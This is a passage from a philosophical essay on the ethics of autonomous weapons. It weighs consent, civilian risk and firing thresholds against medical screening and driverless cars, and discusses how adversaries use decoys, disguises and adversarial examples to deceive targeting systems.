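If soldiers lose their right not to be attacked by threatening people, nobody needs their consent. Skerker and colleagues instead explain the loss by a martial contract. They don't claim that soldiers actually sign such a contract, or even think about it. They start from a duty to support just institutions, abroad as well as at home, which is why a tourist should obey the local police. Soldiers who defend their own country must accept that foreign soldiers may do the same for theirs. By volunteering, they take on a role in which each side may attack the other within the rules of war. The argument against autonomous weapons then runs roughly as follows:

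1. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to those who can have duties in return.
2. Having such duties requires an understanding of why a human life matters, which comes from having a life to lose and projects to care about.
3. Machines lack this understanding, even if they follow every rule of war.
4. Soldiers who have permission to attack can't pass it on to something that could not have received it directly.
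5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against soldiers wrongs them.

A wounded volunteer therefore has no reason to resent the enemy soldier who shot him, but may resent an officer who sent a machine to shoot him. Skerker and colleagues compare the officer to an accountant who has a client's permission to see her financial papers but may not send them to another firm without asking her.

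The comparison is of limited help, because the client would have no complaint if the accountant put her figures into a spreadsheet. The argument depends on whether an autonomous weapon is more like the other firm or the spreadsheet. Skerker and colleagues concede that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a tool, and that the person who uses it does the killing. The Harpy, which can't recognise a surrender, seems to be a tool in this sense. They object to a future weapon that follows the rules at least as well as soldiers do.

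They aim to explain why many people find the idea of being killed by a machine so repellent. They don't claim that the objection outweighs every benefit of such a weapon, or expect to convince people who reject the moral equality of soldiers.

### A contract between states

Benbaji defends a different contract, in which soldiers waive their right not to be attacked if three conditions hold. The rules of war must benefit everyone they apply to, the rules must be fair, and soldiers must accept them by taking on the role. The second and third conditions don't depend on what soldiers privately believe. Benbaji compares soldiers to a religious couple who think marriage can never end, but who accept the terms of a law that allows divorce by marrying under it.

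McMahan replies that consent to good rules doesn't always make killing permissible. Suppose a society can keep order only through duels, and a villain falsely accuses an honest man and challenges him. The man accepts to clear his name but refuses to shoot, and the villain kills him. The villain still had no right to kill him. Benbaji answers that soldiers, unlike duellists, act for their state. He compares them to an executioner who carries out a mistaken sentence. In his view, the state violates the innocent prisoner's rights, and the executioner is responsible only for doing the job humanely. McMahan doesn't think a social convention can relieve someone of responsibility for an intentional killing.

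If Benbaji is right, a soldier is permitted to fight in an unjust war because his state acts through him. A state could also act through a machine, so it is unclear why the contract should exclude machines. *War by Agreement* (Benbaji and Statman 2019) treats the UN Charter and the laws of war as contracts between states, which act for their citizens. States could presumably agree to allow or forbid attacks by autonomous weapons. Such an agreement would morally bind soldiers only if it was fair and benefited all sides, which is doubtful if only a few rich countries can afford the weapons.

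The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how an authoritarian government can give up its citizens' rights on their behalf. The citizens may follow its laws out of habit or fear, which is a poor basis for giving up a right to life. If only citizens of fair states count as having accepted the rules, the contract covers only a few countries. If Benbaji and Statman reply that an agreement binds people when decent individuals would have entered it, then it makes no difference whether the ruler signs, and the argument depends on hypothetical consent rather than an actual contract.

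### Conscripts, artillery and mines

Conscripts make the problem of consent harder. Skerker and colleagues set them aside, saying only that a more complex argument would cover them. Benbaji includes them, arguing that a man who joins the army to avoid prison still decides to join, just as a mugging victim decides to hand over his wallet. The victim's decision doesn't justify the mugger in keeping the wallet, but Benbaji replies that the army is part of a fair system that benefits everyone, so others may reasonably expect the conscript to accept the role's burdens.

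This makes the conscript's position similar to the pedestrian's. Neither chose the system, and each could avoid it only by giving up a great deal, so its defenders appeal to its benefits rather than to consent. But a more capable taxi reduces the pedestrian's risk of death, while a more capable weapon may increase the conscript's. It would also be odd for the contract to apply only to volunteers. Using an autonomous weapon against a trench would then wrong the volunteers there by breaking the contract, but that objection wouldn't cover the conscripts beside them, who had agreed to even less.

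Artillery raises a different difficulty, since gunners, like an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, often don't know whom they will hit. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves, two of the three philosophers behind the martial contract, argued that such cases show there is no real moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. With Skerker, they now answer that a missile officer on a submarine still makes the decision to attack, and can think about what it means to kill people whose lives matter to them as much as his does to him.

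That answer is harder to give for mines. A soldier who buries one doesn't know who will step on it, or when, and may be dead by then. If he still counts as attacking whoever steps on it, then an officer who launches an autonomous weapon seems to attack whoever it hits. If he doesn't, mines break the contract as well. Skerker and colleagues can reply that a mine is only a simple tool, but then the objection applies to a landmine only if it can tell soldiers from civilians, the same odd consequence that Purves and colleagues accepted. A soldier who wanted to surrender might well prefer a weapon that could recognise his raised hands to one that couldn't.

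### When do enemy civilians gain?

Enemy civilians have not agreed to the risk from autonomous weapons, but Simpson and Müller argue that they can still benefit from these weapons. An army that sends machines makes its own soldiers safer and exposes enemy civilians to a new danger, so these civilians seem to be like the walkers in the world of Toads. In Simpson and Müller's view, though, the alternative in a war is an attack by human soldiers, who also kill civilians unjustly. If a civilian's risk of unjust death is r1 from an all-human army and r2 from an army with autonomous weapons, the civilian benefits when r2 is lower than r1.

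Simpson and Müller compare an autonomous weapon to a dam above a valley where floods sometimes drown villagers. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Simpson and Müller admit that the soldiers who stay at home gain more than the enemy civilians do. An equal division of the risk might be fairer, but they think that the technology can't provide one, and that it would be worse to refuse to make anyone safer unless everybody gains equally.

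Skerker and colleagues would not accept this as a complete defence. They think civilians, too, give up some protection against unintended harm, because they want their own army to defend them even though it will endanger foreign civilians. But they think civilians give up this protection only towards people who can appreciate what the deaths mean, so a machine that caused as many civilian deaths as a careful officer would still wrong them. This view is hard to accept if the machine would cause far fewer deaths. A mother in the city under attack would surely care more about whether her children survived than about whether the attacker could feel reluctance.

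The claim that civilians benefit is easier to dispute on the facts. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons are impermissible if they increase the risk to civilians, even if they save the attacker's soldiers. They add that r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible. An army therefore can't justify an error-prone weapon merely by showing that its infantry makes more mistakes. If a remote operator using the same sensors would make fewer mistakes than the weapon, the weapon should presumably be compared with that operator.

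A more accurate weapon may also do little to protect civilians if the main danger comes from commanders choosing the wrong targets. A contribution published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that military strategy, rather than rogue combatants, causes most unlawful deaths. Commanders may also order more attacks because each one seems safer. If civilian deaths per attack halve but the number of attacks triples, total civilian deaths rise by half.

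The same is true if the weapon makes war more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has a 1% chance of being at war in a given year, and that war would give each civilian a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unjustly killed. A civilian's overall risk for the year is 1 in 100,000. Autonomous weapons halve the danger during a war, but they also make leaders more willing to fight, which raises the chance of war to 3%. The overall risk is now 1.5 in 100,000. Civilians benefit from the weapon once a war has started, but they would have been safer if nobody had built it. Simpson and Müller call the worry that such weapons make war more likely serious, and they don't claim to have answered it.

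Finally, some civilians may be worse off even if the average risk falls. Simpson and Müller suggest that machines could look for the pick-up trucks with mounted guns used by Islamic State fighters in Syria. A plumber who carries long pipes on his truck might face more danger from such a machine than from soldiers, even if his neighbours were safer. He would have the same complaint as the wheelchair users, and it is just as strong in war.

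### The people the weapon protects

Soldiers in the army that uses the weapon stand to gain most, because a machine can take their place in dangerous attacks. Those who still fight beside it risk being mistaken for the enemy, and a soldier under orders can't refuse that risk the way a patient can refuse a scan. Enemy soldiers usually don't gain this protection. A more accurate weapon is more likely to kill them while they are fighting, although it may make them safer once they surrender.

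The table assumes that the machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

| Who is at risk | Actual consent | Hypothetical consent | Ex ante benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | To the treatment, often not to the AI | Usually | Yes |
| Taxi passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian | No | Yes, if their own risk falls | Yes, unless they belong to a group the car endangers more |
| Other driver | To driving, but not to driverless cars | Yes, if their own risk falls | Yes, with the same exception |
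| Enemy volunteer | Disputed, and perhaps only to attacks by people | Disputed | Mostly no, except perhaps after surrender |
| Enemy conscript | At most under threat | Disputed | Mostly no, except perhaps after surrender |
| Enemy civilian | No | Perhaps, if their overall risk falls | Only if more attacks or more wars don't cancel it |
| Army's own soldiers | Partly, since they act under orders | Usually | Yes, often the largest |

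## Who pays for a mistake?

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people still makes some, and whoever sets it up can usually choose which kind it makes more often. A false positive is acting on someone who lacks the feature sought, such as doing a biopsy on a man without cancer. A false negative is failing to act on someone who has it, such as telling a man with cancer that he is well. Requiring stronger evidence before the machine acts leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives.

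### How sure is sure enough?

Many programs report a probability p, for instance that a patient has cancer. The system, or its user, acts when p is above the decision threshold. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the best threshold from the cost of a false positive, C_fp, and the cost of a false negative, C_fn. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

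- Acting is a mistake if the feature is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp.
- Not acting is a mistake if the feature is present, so its expected cost is p × C_fn.

Acting is better when the first cost is smaller than the second. Rearranged, this gives the rule:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The probability threshold for acting depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other, and it can be far below 50%. Elkan notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

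Suppose missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor should then do a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2%, so even a patient who is very probably healthy can warrant one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a threshold of 2% or 3% as plausible for skin cancer, where the procedure is minor, but too low for prostate cancer, where a biopsy hurts and can cause sepsis.

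Now suppose a commander must decide whether to fire at a man who may be a fighter or a farmer. Firing at a farmer kills an innocent person. Sparing a fighter does less harm on average, because he may never hit anyone. If a spared fighter has a one in nine chance of killing one of the commander's soldiers, and the farmer's life and the soldier's count equally, then firing at a farmer is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter. The threshold for firing is therefore 9/(9+1), or a 90% probability that the man is a fighter.

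If the commander counts a foreign civilian's life at a tenth of a soldier's, the weight given to a false positive drops from 9 to 0.9. With the same sensors, software and evidence, the threshold falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, so the commander may fire at a man who is more likely to be a farmer than a fighter.

| Decision | Cost of false positive | Cost of false negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
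| Biopsy | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Strike, all lives equal | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Strike, foreign civilian counted at a tenth | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

The assumption that correct decisions have zero cost is also doubtful in war, because it gives no weight to the fighter's death. Elkan's full formula can include a cost for that death. If the cost is 0.5, the threshold for the strike with equal lives rises from 90% to about 95%. If it is 1 or more, the commander should never fire, even when certain that the target is a fighter. McMahan and Leveringhaus think a soldier's death can be bad even when killing him is permissible, so they have reason to prefer the higher threshold.

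### Whose values set the threshold?

In medicine, the patient can usually say how much worse one mistake would be than another. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor would do a biopsy only if the risk of such a cancer were at least 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A man with young children might want a lower threshold, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one. Someone who would agree to a biopsy at a 20% risk but not below it treats a missed cancer as four times worse, by the calculation in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*.

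Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, but *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tests thresholds up to 30%. It compares a model that uses scans and a blood test with a simpler rule in about 260 patients. At a 25% threshold, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. A patient can decide for himself whether the lower chance of a biopsy is worth the higher chance of a missed cancer, because he faces both.

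In a strike, no one person bears the risk of both kinds of error. A false positive kills a civilian, while a false negative endangers the attacker's soldiers. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) calls wrongly believing that a fighter is a civilian the most significant threat to a combatant, because the fighter may use the opportunity to attack. The civilian would want the attacker to be close to 100% certain before striking, and the soldiers might want a much lower threshold. The soldiers' side sets the threshold and has no reason to consult the civilian.

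Counting all lives equally would remove the bias, but the formula would still add up harms regardless of who bears them. That is not a problem when one patient bears them all. A painful biopsy lowers the patient's own risk of dying from cancer, whereas the farmer gets nothing in return if his death makes a soldier safer. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, and Simpson and Müller cite John Rawls, Robert Nozick and T. M. Scanlon for the objection that utilitarianism ignores it. Gains to some people do not simply cancel losses to others, so even the 90% threshold needs a defence beyond the arithmetic.

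### A minimum that the stakes cannot lower

A commander can arrive at a low threshold while giving every life equal weight. Suppose the man, if he is a fighter, would kill three soldiers on average. The harm of sparing a fighter is then 27, or 9 for each death, and the threshold falls to 9/36, or 25%. The commander could fire at someone three times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects such weighing because it would sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Haque argues that it ignores the moral difference between killing someone by wrongly firing and failing to stop someone else from killing by wrongly holding fire. Haque would therefore forbid soldiers to fire unless they reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the required certainty would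 still depend on how bad each error would be, but killing would count for more than letting die. Planned attacks on people who pose no immediate threat would almost always require conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. Soldiers would also have to take whatever risk was necessary to become sure enough, or hold their fire.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, so the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. It rejects giving killing extra weight once that minimum is met, which it calls double-counting. It adds that the extra weight would matter little anyway when soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

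Such duties may explain why soldiers take risks for their comrades, but it is less clear that they justify shifting risks to other people. A mother may save her own drowning child before a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that she may endanger the stranger's child to make her own safer.

A minimum of 50% would stop the commander who counts a foreign civilian at a tenth, because his threshold is 47%. It would not stop one who counts a foreign civilian at an eighth, because that threshold is about 53%. The minimum therefore prevents the worst results of biased weights but does not correct the bias in thresholds above 50%.

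The law also lets the required certainty vary. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professor Michael Schmitt explains that under the US military's revised manual on the law of war, commanders had to presume that people were civilians unless the available information indicated otherwise. They could attack despite some doubt if they acted in good faith and took feasible precautions. Relevant circumstances included the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Schmitt concludes that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, as the formula also implies.

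Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, criticised treating the certainty required for an attack as a single threshold. A program can partly meet that criticism by calculating a new threshold for each situation, but somebody must still decide how much weight it gives each kind of error. The legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would do, and the attacker makes the first judgment.

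### What happens to the people wrongly flagged?

Even a fairly accurate machine can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it examines 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants and 980 are civilians. It flags 95% of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the civilians (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 combatants and 49 civilians, so only 28% of the 68 people flagged are combatants.

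An officer who hears that the machine is "95% accurate" may easily think that a flagged person is 95% likely to be a combatant, when the actual probability is 28%. The mistake matters because 28% is far above the threshold for a biopsy but far below the 90% threshold for the strike, and below even the 47% threshold of the commander who discounts foreign lives.

If the machine were screening for cancer, the clinic would call the 49 healthy people back for more tests. They would spend an anxious week or two, and some would have a needle biopsy, but nearly all would then go home. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which concerns Germany's breast screening, lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of false positives. If an army attacked everyone the machine flagged, it would attack 49 civilians,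 and no later test could undo the harm.

An army could instead use the flag as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It would again flag about 18 of the combatants and two or three of the civilians, so about 88% of the people flagged twice would be combatants, still slightly short of 90%. The second test helps much less if it repeats the first one's errors, as it might if a shovel looks like a rifle in images from both cameras.

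The result also depends heavily on where the army uses the machine. If 980 of the 1,000 people were combatants, as might be true near a trench, the same machine would correctly flag 931 of them and wrongly flag only one civilian. Elkan shows how to correct a program's probabilities when the proportion of combatants changes, as long as the members of each group look the same as before. That condition would not hold if fighters disguised themselves.

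*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows these proportions in a Swedish screening trial of 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI program sorted the scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
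| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 30% | 26% |

The program helped radiologists find 76 more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and it reduced readings by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to find cancers that the screening had missed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

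This is a very good result for screening, even though most of the women recalled did not have cancer. The specificity was much higher than in the example of the 1,000 people, but cancer was rarer, affecting about eight women in 1,000, so a similar share of the flags were correct. A weapon that attacked people in these proportions would hit more than two people by mistake for every intended target.

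### How reliable does a machine have to be?

Simpson and Müller argue that a weapon could be permissible even if it sometimes killed civilians by mistake. They start from the tolerance level, their term for how reliable an engineered system must be. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, under vehicles of up to five tons. The driver is responsible if the bridge collapses because he takes a seven-ton truck across, and the engineer is responsible if it collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

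For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets the required standard. Simpson and Müller's example is mefloquine, a drug that prevents malaria but can cause hallucinations. Suppose at most 1 in 1,000 patients should have this side effect. If one patient, Andy, starts hallucinating, his case alone doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. Regulators have to count the side effects among many patients and compare them with the protection the drug provides. The manufacturer may owe Andy compensation even if it wasn't wrong to sell the drug.

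Simpson and Müller treat weapons the same way. The tolerance level might allow one civilian death for every 100 combatants attacked, so a single wrongful death would not show that the weapon was unacceptable. The dead civilian would still have had a right not to be attacked. They borrow Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which can be permissible, and violating it, which cannot. Someone who diverts a runaway tram towards one worker to save five infringes that worker's right but, on this view, does not violate it.

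They recognise that the bridge is an easier case, because the people who cross it choose to and benefit from it. A weapon shifts risk onto people who have not agreed to it, so its tolerance level is set by the stricter of their two conditions: enemy civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

Lenman's example of 20 million people, who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, also illustrates why Simpson and Müller accept unequal gains. One policy removes the risk for half of them and lowers it to 1 in a million for the others. Another lowers it to 1 in 2 million for everybody. Both policies lead to ten expected deaths. The second is fairer, but Simpson and Müller would accept the first if it were the only one available. They argue that rejecting it on grounds of equality would also mean rejecting rescues like Oskar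 Schindler's.

This account answers the objection about separate persons better than the threshold formula does, because it is based on each civilian's own risk. It also rules out Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin's 2005 view that soldiers may increase the risk to enemy civilians to reduce the risk to themselves. An army whose soldiers now fire only when they are 90% sure could not normally justify replacing them with equally perceptive machines that fire at 47% confidence, because more civilians would die.

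The requirement that risk be as low as technology allows does not by itself settle how much risk to accept. An army can always lower the risk to civilians by raising the weapon's threshold for firing, until the weapon never fires at all. If the requirement doesn't mean that, it must mean the lowest risk compatible with some level of military success. Somebody then has to decide how much risk to accept for how much success, which again raises the question of whose weights to use.

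The conflict of interests between those who approve a weapon and those it may harm matters most here. Officials who approve bridges and medicines work for the people who will use them, but a government that approves a weapon works for the side that will fire it. That government also pays for better sensors, while much of the benefit goes to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller conclude that governments have a duty to test and license such weapons, and that international organisations should hold badly governed states to account. An impartial regulator could in principle apply their standard despite the conflict of interests, but they give no reason to expect a warring government to be impartial.

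The attacker also does much of the counting of civilian deaths. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. One in five of the strikes killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times what the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from intelligence that mistook civilians for combatants. Because the official figures differ so much from an outside count, it is hard to know how much risk human armies impose on civilians, let alone whether machines have lowered it.

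The US military's more recent reporting on civilian casualties has drawn similar criticism. In its report for 2025, the Department of Defense claimed "a strong record of compliance with the law of war" (Human Rights Watch, *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings*, 2026). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had admitted its biggest incidents of civilian harm in years but had not accounted for dozens of victims. Governments can evidently cooperate on protecting foreign civilians, but they can also decline to take part. In September 2026, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation, although the United States had helped to found the group (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

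### Patients against patients, passengers against pedestrians

Medicine also sometimes trades one person's interests against another's. In the Swedish trial, the 772 women with false alarms were different people from the 338 whose cancers the screening found. A national programme can't easily give each woman her own threshold, so some women get a higher or lower one than they would choose. This is easier to defend than the strike because each woman could have been in either group, expected to benefit, and could decline the scan. A test for an infectious disease is harder to leave to the patient, because a missed case can harm people who never took the test.

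Gommers suggested that radiologists freed from reading scans could do other work, which might shorten patients' waits (AJMC, 2026). The women screened in Sweden lost nothing, since the program also found more cancers. But if a hospital adopted a slightly less accurate program to save time, the women screened there would bear a risk for the benefit of other patients.

A driverless car makes such trade-offs whenever it decides whether to brake. If it brakes hard for a plastic bag, the passenger gets a jolt and the car behind may run into it. If it fails to brake for a child, the child may die. If the second mistake is weighted as 1,000 times worse than the first, the car should brake when the probability of a child is above about 0.1%. The company sets these weights, and its paying passengers feel every needless stop. But the company can lose its licence if its car kills a child, so its interests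 only partly conflict with the child's.

The conflict is sharper when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, with a 30% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall, with a 10% chance of killing its passenger. A car programmed to weigh both lives equally will swerve. If it is programmed to give the pedestrian's life a quarter of the weight of the passenger's, the 30% risk counts as only 7.5% and the car stays in its lane, discounting a stranger's life just as the commander did.

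Eggert asks, but doesn't settle, whether a car may favour its passengers in this way and whether the manufacturer, the state or the individual has the authority to decide. A manufacturer that sells passenger-first cars is deciding in advance about the lives of people who never bought one. This weakens the argument that a driver's freedom to put her own life first supports a car that protects its owner, because that driver is deciding about her own life.

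People who walk as often as they ride have a selfish reason to prefer impartial cars. In emergencies like this one, impartial cars would expose them to a 10% risk as passengers, while cars that favoured passengers would expose them to a 30% risk as pedestrians. Someone who always rides would be safer in a car that favoured passengers. A state can still require cars to be impartial, because it answers to both passengers and pedestrians. But an army and the foreign civilians it endangers usually share no government that could impose such a rule.

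## What changes when people try to deceive the machine?

A threshold for firing is only as good as the probabilities behind it, and an enemy has every reason to make those probabilities wrong. Unlike pedestrians, who want a driverless taxi to detect them, soldiers would want an armed drone to mistake them for vegetation.

### Bad weather and clever opponents

Snow makes an environment difficult for a drone because it makes tanks harder to recognise, but it doesn't change in response to the drone's mistakes. An environment responds when the people in it study a machine's mistakes and act to cause more of them. Dombrovszki borrows a similar distinction from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In a friendly environment, people try to make their signals clear, as a cyclist does by sticking out an arm before turning. In a hostile one, they use camouflage and mimicry.

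Engineers often test a system on a large, fixed collection of examples and report how often it is wrong:

average error = sum over all inputs of (how often the input occurs × chance of a mistake on it)

An input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the system always gets it wrong. But opponents who discover such an input can make it common.

Suppose a weapon errs on 1% of ordinary inputs. Opponents use a disguise in 30% of encounters, and the disguise works 80% of the time. If the weapon makes no other mistakes in those encounters, its total error is:

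0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 80% = 24.7%

A weapon that was 99% accurate in tests would therefore get about a quarter of its encounters wrong. Halving its error rate on ordinary inputs would barely help, leaving the total error rate above 24%. If opponents noticed how well the disguise worked and used it in 90% of encounters, the total would rise to about 72%. Engineers could respond by retraining the system. If the disguise then worked only 10% of the time, and opponents still used it in 30% of encounters, the total would fall to 3.7%, at least until somebody found a better disguise.

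Systems that learn from examples can also fail in ways people don't expect. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that a human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, whereas a program may cope with the heaviest snow but fail because of a bumper sticker. The program relies on whatever patterns distinguished its training examples, and some of those patterns mean nothing to a person. In 2017, researchers at MIT made a model turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it round. An error like that could meet the 90% threshold for a strike, so requiring higher confidence is not a reliable defence.

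Opponents may also tamper with the training examples. Kwik compares this to secretly teaching soldiers to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. The soldiers do well on every mission until they enter a building with a red carpet. Soldiers would ask their instructors about such an odd rule, but a program just learns it. Machines that run the same software share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on the whole fleet.

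### Decoys in Ukraine

People fall for tricks as well. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. This revealed that the Russians held the trench.

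Much of the deception in this war now concerns drones. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its attack drones. The decoys are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded by developing cheaper interceptors, including a $2,500 drone, so shooting down a decoy may now cost less than building one.

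Russia uses inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defence systems as decoys, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China supplies more and more of them. Russian forces have also set up mannequins along roads in occupied territory to imitate mobile air defence teams, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). Sometimes they leave a dummy weapon in plain view near a well-hidden real one, as Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes.

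These reports show that armies consider decoys worth the money, but they don't show how often decoys deceive a machine that chooses its own targets. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal and "not an observed result". Maurin adds that a system can learn to recognise decoys it has encountered before.

A successful decoy may do no moral harm. A drone that blows up an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes money but kills nobody, and a mannequin may save a soldier's life. An error rate of 25% is much worse if the errors kill civilians than if they only waste shots, so the harm depends largely on what the opponents imitate.

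### What the law allows

The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*. The treaty text quoted in Price (2020) allows a ruse to mislead an enemy or tempt him to act recklessly, but not to exploit his trust in the law's protections.

Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or protects the enemy himself, while intending to betray that belief. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, explains that the law prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be wounded. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, considers posing as a civilian or a medic in order to kill the worst form of perfidy.

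Ruses are harder to distinguish from perfidy when the enemy is a machine. Kwik imagines soldiers whose uniforms carry a pattern that makes them invisible to a program, which resembles camouflage. A different pattern might make the program label them "civilian". The weapon does not fire in either case, but the second pattern may be perfidious, even if it looks meaningless to people.

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes an imaginary convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmit humanitarian codes. An enemy program classifies the convoy as medical, and a second program withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill people. The legal definition of perfidy refers to an adversary's "confidence", but no person believed the signal. The article argues that the attack is still perfidy because the signal caused the enemy's system to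 hold fire, as the law requires for medical vehicles, and the attackers exploited that.

The argument is persuasive. The more reliably a machine respects a red cross, the more an enemy can gain by displaying a false one, which the article calls a "compliance paradox". If exploiting such a machine were legal, armies would have a strong incentive to build machines that ignore protective signs, and real ambulances would lose their protection. But a ban helps only if it deters people, and a government can claim that its system learned the trick by itself.

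### When fighters imitate civilians

Suppose a weapon monitors a village with 200 civilians and ten fighters, and attacks only people in enemy uniform. If the fighters change into farm clothes and the army leaves the weapon unchanged, it will attack none of them. The army could make it ignore clothing and use other signs, such as how people move. If the new version identifies eight of the ten fighters but also flags 5% of the civilians, it will attack eight fighters and ten civilians. The civilians are then in much greater danger than before, although they have done nothing different.

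The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the army should not accept the second version merely because it catches more fighters. But an army that keeps losing soldiers to fighters dressed as farmers will be under pressure to accept it.

Opponents may even want the machine to choose the wrong targets. During the Second World War, Britain gave Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. Kwik presumes the aim was to draw the bombs away from military targets. Someone who deceives an autonomous weapon might similarly not care what it hits instead. Others might want civilians to die, because public anger could force the army to withdraw the weapon. Kwik would consider how foreseeable the harm was to decide when the main responsibility for protecting civilians passes from the weapon's user to the deceiver.

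### Does everyone want a clear line?

Dombrovszki accepts that battlefields are hostile environments, but he doesn't think this affects telling fighters from civilians. He thinks everyone has an interest in keeping that particular distinction clear.

Many of the decoys in Ukraine are consistent with this. Inflatable tanks and mannequins set up as air defence crews imitate military targets rather than making fighters look like civilians. Regular armies also have their own reasons to wear uniforms, such as avoiding friendly fire.

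But people can want everyone to follow a rule and still gain by breaking it themselves. A guerrilla might want all fighters to wear uniforms because his family would be safer. He himself would be safer still if he alone took his off, and other people would bear much of the added risk. Fighters do share the interest that Dombrovszki describes, but it doesn't settle what each of them has reason to do.

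The law seems to assume that looking different from civilians doesn't always serve fighters' interests. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, it requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Irregular fighters who can't do so must at least carry their weapons openly. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) treats punishing perfidy as a way to give fighters an incentive to look different from civilians, which they would hardly need if doing so always served their interests.

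Better machines could make soldiers more tempted to disguise themselves as civilians. If a weapon always recognises a uniform and never attacks anyone in ordinary clothes, a soldier near it is in extreme danger until he changes clothes, and then he is safe from it. Soldiers may therefore stop wearing uniforms, and the weapon's good record against uniformed soldiers would no longer predict how well it performs.

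### Recognising surrender

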